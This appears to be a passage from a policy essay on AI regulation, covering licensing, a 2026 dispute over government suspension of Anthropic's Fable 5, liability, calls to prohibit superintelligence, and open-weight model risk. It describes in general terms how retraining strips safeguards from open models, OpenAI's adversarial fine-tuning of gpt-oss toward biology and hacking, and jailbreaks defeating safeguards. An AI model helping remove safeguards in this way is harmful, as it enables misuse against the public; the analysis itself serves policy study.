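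That second question could greatly affect the hiring software described earlier. To pass an effectiveness test, the vendor would have to show that applicants whom the program ranked highly did better at the job. A program that discriminated might fail, but so might one that treated everyone equally and chose no better than chance. A licence designed around catastrophic risk would depend on whether a model could help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, and neither question would be part of the review.

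The two versions also rest on different views of the companies. Anderljung and colleagues expected developers, who have much of the expertise, to contribute to the standards. The *Zero Trust* groups assumed that companies would not regulate themselves, and they preferred simple prohibitions that leave little to negotiate, including bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing. They also wanted to stop the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI businesses. For these groups, a licensing system that left a few large approved companies in charge would reproduce part of the problem.

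Both camps therefore accept that the burden of proof can lie with the developer, but they differ over what it must prove and who should remain in the market afterwards. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework showed that their tests can be combined on paper, but this is harder in a law that covers few systems. The senators' bill of autumn 2025 would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the harms listed in the bill include serious erosion of civil liberties and competition as well as loss of control. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out most hiring software, and any new definition of an advanced system would need a joint resolution of Congress.

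### The US government and model releases in 2026

The American debate about licensing was hypothetical until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework under which developers would involve the government before releasing frontier models. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, described the order as light-touch. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, it gave the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing.

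Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version the company had released to the public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export the models or make them available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

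Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until national-security agencies had strengthened their defences.

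The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law covers goods and technology that leave the country or pass to foreigners, whereas a person who types a question into a chatbot receives only the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats whether such access counts as an export as unsettled. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Lawfare took as a sign that existing law might not cover it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

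Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, once the department had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 26 June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework, but it declined to publish it.

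*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Adam Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The order did not oblige OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, pointed out that the framework was still secret, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

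"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on the companies, but the system lacked the clear requirements that make a licence useful to an applicant. A company applying for a drug licence knows which trials to run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) observed that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew which safety standards would satisfy the administration.

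### Reactions to discretionary power

When the government stopped the release of a model, people who had long wanted it to have that power generally did not welcome the move. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from a newsletter sympathetic to concerns about AI safety, accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight and that a licensing system might be necessary. But it called the new system "the worst version of one", because officials had acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about safety or was a reprisal. Anthropic repeated its support for a power to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

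The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that had fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, went further and argued that restricting access to AI models raised the same free-speech concerns. It conceded, however, that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules if they were rational and evenhanded. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objected that the order dealt with cyber risks but omitted privacy, civil liberties and public safety.

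Others thought the government had too little formal power. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, welcomed the plan for a government benchmark that could measure dangerous hacking abilities, but regretted that the administration would not make review mandatory. Another essay there argued that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department avoided that obstacle, at least for a time, by relying on export law, and Anthropic complied the same day.

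These events strengthened an objection that had received less attention in 2023, when critics worried mainly that the state knew too little to license models. By mid-2026 they also worried that a president might misuse the power. The Center for American Progress gave the example of an administration that secretly gives its own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. Giving the state more expertise would not prevent that. The think tank proposed a law that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

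The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte three weeks after Fable's return, took much the same approach. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

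Under such a law, the time limits alone would not have brought Fable back sooner, since it was gone for only 19 days. The law would have made more difference at the start, by requiring the Secretary to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and normally to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing it.

The bill lets developers make the initial decision to release, and supporters of regulation disagreed about whether that was adequate. Encode AI, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute and Secure AI Now each called the bill an improvement or the strongest federal proposal so far, but asked for changes. Their comments appear in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The sponsor chose which comments to include, so the collection is weak evidence of how many groups were unhappy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was more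 critical. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, objected that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model would perform the cost-benefit analysis themselves, though he credited the bill for giving the government a way to halt deployment.

Carson's organisation also backed the AI Kill Switch Act, as did the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The bill would impose duties to keep a working means of shutting a system down and give the government power to order its use (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). These groups supported a power that operates after deployment, even though some of them want much stricter control beforehand.

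### The call for prohibition

The strictest demand came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later repeated the call for a prohibition. The statement's signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

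Several prominent people who favour some regulation did not sign the statement. They include Altman and Amodei, who had both signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, publicly dismissed the later statement as too vague to turn into policy.

Ball is right that banning superintelligence would be difficult. A law would have to define superintelligence before anybody had built it, and inspectors would need to recognise a forbidden project from its early stages. Researchers might also have to build something close to the banned system to show that it was safe. If governments let a single international laboratory do this work, it would gain the concentrated power that many supporters of regulation fear. A ban by one country would leave developers elsewhere free to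 continue.

Responding to the suggestion that the statement was extreme, Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point about the first condition, because a prohibition that ends when developers prove safety resembles a licence with a very high standard of proof. The second condition, public support, goes beyond ordinary licensing. A drug company with excellent trial results does not also have to show that the public wants the drug. Under the statement, people could accept that superintelligence was perfectly controllable and still refuse it because they did not want machines to replace them at work or make decisions for them.

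### Liability

Liability imposes no requirements on a developer before release. Someone who is harmed can sue, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. The prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to be careful, and the developer usually knows more than any official about how to reduce the risk. The state does not have to list dangerous abilities in advance, but its courts must be able to work out afterwards what went wrong.

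A person injured by an AI system normally has to show that the company was at fault or the product was defective, and that this caused the injury. This can be difficult because the evidence is on the company's computers. When a vendor has adapted another firm's model and an employer has changed the settings, each can blame the others. A rejected job applicant may not know that she has a claim.

Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But a company worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million. It has little financial reason to spend $50 million on removing the risk, even though this would prevent $100 million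 in expected damage. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but it can't cover human extinction, because no insurer could pay and no court would be left to order payment.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement.

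A revised Product Liability Directive survived, and covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for discrimination alone. It therefore helps a patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software more than an applicant rejected by a biased program, who must rely on discrimination law.

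US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish specified information about their models.

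Lummis's bill offers companies protection from liability claims in exchange for disclosure. This may appeal to people who mainly want information about frontier models, but for a consumer group it takes away a remedy that people already have. Anthropic rejects the trade in its framework, stating that compliance with federal rules should not by itself give immunity under state law. OpenAI also proposed liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but Khan notes that it left this as a single principle and that a workable standard still has to be written.

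### What the groups could settle

Disputes about the strength of an instrument are unusually easy to compromise on because there are options between a published report and a full licence. These include a compulsory evaluation without a veto, a veto that only a court can enforce, and an emergency order that expires. Lawmakers can also start with a weaker power and strengthen it as tests improve. The response to the FRONTIER Act suggests that several catastrophic-risk groups will accept a power to stop a model in an emergency when they can't get prior approval. However, welcoming a bill is easier than accepting a final deal, and none of these groups has yet had to give up a stricter law to get this one.

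Better evidence would help with the dispute over expertise. If government testers repeatedly found dangers that companies had missed, Guha and colleagues would have less reason to doubt an agency's expertise. If dangerous models became cheap enough for thousands of people to train, Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing would be much stronger. But good tests would not reassure a civil-liberties group that fears political abuse. It needs limits on officials' power, such as published criteria, a hearing and review by an independent court. In return, it might accept a narrow power to block releases, which EFF's statement does not rule out.

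Present-harm groups have already asked for prior approval, so they don't oppose it in principle. But they are unlikely to accept a licensing system that lets a few large companies dominate the market and includes no check for discrimination. A legislature could meet part of that objection by requiring separate tests for hiring or lending software and giving small applicants public funding. *Zero Trust* calls for breaking the link between cloud companies and AI developers, which would be much harder to fit into the same bill because it would change who owns the industry.

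For catastrophic-risk groups, the demand closest to a core belief is that somebody outside the company must be able to stop a dangerous model. Most of them seem to care less about whether that person is a licensing officer, a judge or a cabinet secretary. Groups that want superintelligence prohibited have also shown some tactical flexibility. ControlAI called the Kill Switch Act "a great step in the right direction" and said in the same statement that more was needed to address extinction. It gave up nothing by supporting the bill, so we can't tell from this whether it would accept a strong licensing law in place of a ban. Supporters of a ban who care mainly about safety might accept that trade, but those who insist on public consent would have no reason to, since a regulator's certificate cannot provide it.

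## Open model weights

A regulator can stop a model only while someone controls the copies of its weights. When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the company could disable Fable 5 for everyone because its customers used the model without receiving the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, thousands of people might have had copies by then, and neither the company nor the department could have disabled those copies.

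An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", although many developers publish only the weights and not the training data. Some supporters of regulation see publication as a protection against powerful companies, while others think the law should prevent developers from publishing the most dangerous models.

### What publication changes

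A customer of a closed model sends each question to computers that the developer controls or supervises. The developer can screen the question, refuse to answer, close the customer's account or correct the model when someone finds a flaw. A person who downloads a model's weights can run it on a private computer, where the developer can't see what they do with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer can stop offering the file but can't recall existing copies, which users can share. The developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that people who want to exploit a flaw have a good reason to keep the old one.

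A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard comes with the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests.

Hardware limits who can run the largest open models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Many users will therefore rent servers, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with companies that specialise in hosting models. A government or a rich criminal group could avoid this monitoring by buying its own machines.

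Outsiders can use an open model independently because its developer no longer controls it. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company. A vendor whose hiring software scores women's CVs too low can itself retrain the underlying model. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite one such project, which simulated people's behaviour, including abusive speech. However, a researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source needs the training data as well as the weights.

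### Openness as a check on power

In 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people eventually signed. The statement accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. It called openness "an antidote, not a poison", and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power.

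The statement's signatories included people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), all of which want more accountability from AI companies. They also included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and an investor from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose companies had commercial reasons to favour open models. The two groups therefore agreed on the statement for different reasons. The signatories said they differed on how developers should manage and release open models.

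The argument that open weights spread power does not depend on how dangerous models are. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do, even when many schools, newspapers and public offices rely on it. With an open model, each of these institutions can change the rules for its own copy. A civil-liberties group may value this even if it believes the closed model's developer makes good decisions now, because a later owner or government may not.

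Publishing a model's weights spreads control over its use more than control over the production of models. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Few universities or charities could afford that, and publishing weights does little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and cloud computing. Outsiders still depend on a few companies that are willing to publish. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese. Part of the independence that open weights gave outsiders therefore depended on the Chinese government continuing to tolerate their release.

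### The case against irreversible release

Seger and colleagues accept that open-source software has brought large benefits, but argue that AI models differ from it in ways that favour attackers. When a volunteer finds a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can often fix it within days. Flaws in a model take longer to study, and developers may not know how to fix them. Attackers who have the weights can also remove safeguards or train the model in dangerous new skills, so tests on the original version may not show what a modified one could do.

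They claimed that some future models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but might become safe to publish later as society improved its defences. They did not think the models of 2023 had reached the most extreme level of danger. They also recommended other ways to get some of the benefits of openness, including special access for researchers and auditors and wider participation in decisions about AI.

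Groups focused on catastrophic risk believe that publishing a model's weights removes the last chance to correct a mistake. A licence, an emergency order or a duty to keep a shutdown mechanism, such as the one in California's SB 1047, has little effect on copies that strangers run. A group that campaigns for the power to stop dangerous models therefore can't accept a permanent exemption for all open-weight models. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* in August 2026 that no bill could both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

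The two positions are closer than their slogans make them seem. Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper, now works at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. According to *Media Monitor*, she said in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power.

### How to assess marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. If an encyclopaedia explains how a virus spreads, a model that gives the same explanation adds little. Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment into six steps. They applied them to several kinds of misuse, including the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

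1. **Identify the threat.** An attacker uses an open model to search software for flaws. The attacker may be a lone hacker, a small group or a government.
2. **Measure the existing risk.** Attackers already have free tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. **Examine existing defences.** Companies can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect systems in layers so that one flaw is not enough.
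4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably tell criminals from honest security researchers.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can adapt.** Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and they have better access to their own systems.
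6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models do not greatly favour attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but they found considerable marginal risk and few good defences when it came to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, but open image models let people with no special skills produce pictures of a particular person. These models could run on a phone, and users could easily get around any safeguards.

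Their clearest example of a danger from open models was a present harm, and its victims included people whom consumer and child-safety groups try to protect. The dispute is therefore not simply between groups focused on present harms and groups focused on catastrophic risks. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of general image models, even to prevent this harm. They instead wanted action against models specially adapted for such images and against the people who distribute the images.

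They also reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. The studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps. One might show that a model gives accurate information about a pathogen but not compare the answer with the results of an internet search, while another might include that comparison but leave out new defences.

Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their framework to be the only basis for deciding whether to publish a model. They acknowledge that it has no method for weighing benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside AI takeover scenarios, which are a main concern of catastrophic-risk groups.

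### When small increases add up

Another difficulty is that each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose an untrained person who attempts an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and each new open model multiplies the chance of success by 1.1. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. But the success rate is about 2.6% after ten releases and about 6.7% after twenty, although no single release raised it by as much as one percentage point.

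Measuring every release against the original 1% would show the total increase but exaggerate the effect of any one decision. If nineteen of the models are already public, withholding the twentieth prevents only the last small increase. For a developer deciding about one model, the current baseline is usually the right comparison. A legislature makes a rule for the whole series, so it should compare a future with the rule to a future without it. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows such hypothetical baselines.

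The legislature's comparison depends on how many developers the rule binds. If half of the twenty models come from countries that ignore the rule, the success rate still rises to about 2.6%. Uren (2026) made this kind of baseline argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writing that limits on Anthropic's Mythos mattered less because open models had nearly caught up.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because users may later improve the model or weaken its safeguards. It recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations. These evaluations can warn defenders and inform the next decision, but released weights can't be recalled.

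### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI considered both the absolute danger and the marginal risk before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing only the published version was not enough, because an attacker could retrain it. They therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

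The researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in security contests where the goal is to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level. Compared with other open models, it might have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the larger gpt-oss model. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model's weights.

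This is good evidence about the two dangers OpenAI tested, because few attackers have its staff and training software. It is weaker evidence of what attackers could do with better methods a year or two later. The comparison with other open models also faces the objection about rising baselines, since the next developer could cite gpt-oss to show that its own model added little. The limit at High is more robust because it stays the same however many other models exist. But OpenAI set the limit, ran the tests and made the decision itself, which supporters of mandatory regulation would not accept as a general rule.

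### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Most safeguards train a model not to use something it has learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material, such as detailed texts on pathogens, from the training data before training begins. A later user would then have to train the model on the missing material, which is harder than getting it to reveal what it has already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

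If such methods work on the largest models, they could give both sides much of what they want, since outsiders would still be free to inspect and adapt everything else. But a model might still get the missing knowledge from a document that a user supplies or through a search tool. Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out papers on a few dangerous viruses, but the skills for attacking software are largely those of a good programmer.

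Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on a related approach, modular training, which Anthropic describes as a promising way to make open models safer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes more cautiously that no current approach guarantees safety, although a combination could reduce the risk considerably.

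### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If open models trail closed ones, defenders have time to prepare for abilities that will later be available without safeguards. Researchers measure the lag by finding when closed models first performed as well as today's best open model.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, first put open models' average lag at three months and later found an average of four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, on purpose or by accident, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

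AISI tested hacking abilities directly by giving models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of a closed model from February.

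The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI also considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer network simulations. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The estimates differ too much to show whether the lag is still shrinking, but they all leave defenders less than a year.

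### The release of GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, which could find a software flaw and build a working attack on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By the end of August, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

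Axios reported on 14 August that only selected security partners had access to Z.ai's weights at first, and Z.ai released them to everyone after two weeks of evaluation. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques usually defeated the published model's safeguards but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals, but added that defenders could benefit too.

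Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, took the opposite view. Lambert noted in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release, and he thought this weakened the case for a ban.

His observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that the model is harmless. Victims seldom know which tool an attacker used, and the developer of an open model has no records to check. A month is also a short time to plan, carry out and investigate a serious attack. Still, the release has weakened one of the assumptions behind Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low risk, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Only the defenders Anthropic chose had Mythos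 first, and their lead lasted about five months.

### European, American and Chinese policy

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of an open model is exempt from most of the documentation duty only if it also publishes information about the model's design and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

The limit gives both sides something, because small open projects avoid paperwork and the most capable models get no special treatment. But a developer that publishes a model with systemic risk must reduce dangers it can no longer monitor, so it has to do most of this work before publication. The rules on modification leave another gap. A second company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses a third of the original training compute, but it can remove the model's safeguards with far less.

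President Biden's 2023 executive order required the US Commerce Department to report on open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule them out. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. After President Trump revoked the order, his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models.

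CAISI now does part of the monitoring that the NTIA had recommended. It has tested GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2. But these tests have no legal consequences for a Chinese developer.

Kimi K3 also started a political dispute in July 2026 by nearly matching the best American models, according to Axios. After reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models, technology companies published a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models and that closed systems create single points of failure. Mozilla and the non-profit research group EleutherAI signed the letter. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, according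 to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban and considered open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

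China has also tried to combine openness with control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. If the final rules require a licence before a company publishes a new model abroad, China could delay a release like GLM-5.3. The exemption for existing releases reflects a limit American officials also face, since a government can't control the export of a file that foreigners already have.

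### Staged release and capability triggers

With staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few trusted users, then to more, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. Groups that disagree about whether to publish the weights can then bargain over how long to wait. Z.ai's two weeks allowed its partners to look for flaws, but many organisations take longer than that to install fixes. A six-month delay would protect them better but keep researchers waiting longer. It could also remove much of an open model's commercial value, since a newer closed model might have appeared by then.

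Another alternative is structured access, which lets approved researchers study a model closely without receiving their own copy. Seger and colleagues favour this for models that are too dangerous to publish. Outside experts could test for bias or hidden flaws, but a developer that chooses the experts can exclude its critics. A group concerned about corporate power could therefore accept structured access as a substitute for open weights only if a public body granted the access. Even then, a hospital could not run the model privately, nor could a small company build on it.

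A capability trigger would allow publication unless tests find a specified dangerous ability. Its effect depends on how the authority tests the model. If it tests only the version the developer plans to publish, a model may pass because it refuses harmful requests, even though a user could soon remove the refusals. If the authority requires safeguards that nobody can remove, every highly capable open model may fail, because no reliable way to build them exists. The equal treatment that Amodei proposes could then amount to a ban on the most capable open models. Masnick suspects it would, and says Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good.

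OpenAI's method is a more workable test. The authority could retrain the model as an attacker would and check whether the result exceeds a fixed level of danger. A model with weak safeguards but no dangerous abilities would pass. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing scrutiny on how a model compares with the most advanced closed models, with the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed them. That would save effort, but GLM-5.3 was behind those models and could still build attacks. As closed models improve, this approach would let increasingly dangerous open models avoid the most intensive evaluation.

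A testing requirement would also face legal objections in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections. Civil-liberties groups might insist on such protections even if the courts did not require them.

American rules cannot bind developers in China. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. Hedlin wants the United States to make developing safer open models a national priority, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. This would not require an international agreement. It could help honest users and reduce dependence on China, but criminals would still choose whichever model was most useful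 for their crimes.

### Ordinary, disputed and clearly dangerous models

Supporters of AI regulation have little to disagree about over most models available today. Seger and colleagues thought that openness had brought net benefits up to 2023, and Anthropic does not want to restrict models without dangerous abilities. A group focused on catastrophic risk loses nothing by agreeing to exempt an open model that translates documents or sorts invoices, and the exemption may win a bill support from researchers and small companies.

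Models like GLM-5.3 are harder because the parties disagree about the facts. If investigators traced a series of serious attacks to open models, the claim that openness favours defenders would be much harder to maintain. If investigators with good detection methods found no such attacks for a year, catastrophic-risk groups would have less reason to insist on long delays. Lambert rejected earlier warnings about open models, but in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called an open model as capable as Mythos a more nuanced case, which suggests that evidence can matter. Until better evidence arrives, the groups could agree to delay models above a certain level by some months and set a date to review the rule.

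Suppose instead that a developer wants to publish a model that, after cheap retraining, can guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. The marginal risk would be very high because no other public model can do this, and defenders could not adapt in time because a vaccine would take a year or more. Many supporters of openness would probably agree that the developer should keep the weights private. In 2024, Mozilla and CDT asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating publication (Mozilla, 2024), which is weaker than asking them never to regulate it. But how these groups would act is a guess, because none of them has had to accept a law that blocks a particular model. Mozilla's support for the 2026 letter also shows that it had not softened its general position since 2024.

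People who agree about the virus model could still disagree about who decides which other models belong in that category. A civil-liberties group may suspect that a government will call an inconvenient model dangerous, or that closed companies will help write the test to suit themselves. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies. More evidence about viruses would not address that concern. Legal limits on officials' discretion might, as with licensing, especially if the law also guaranteed outside researchers access to any model it kept private. Subsidies for open-source start-ups would probably do much less, because the same officials and companies would remain in charge.

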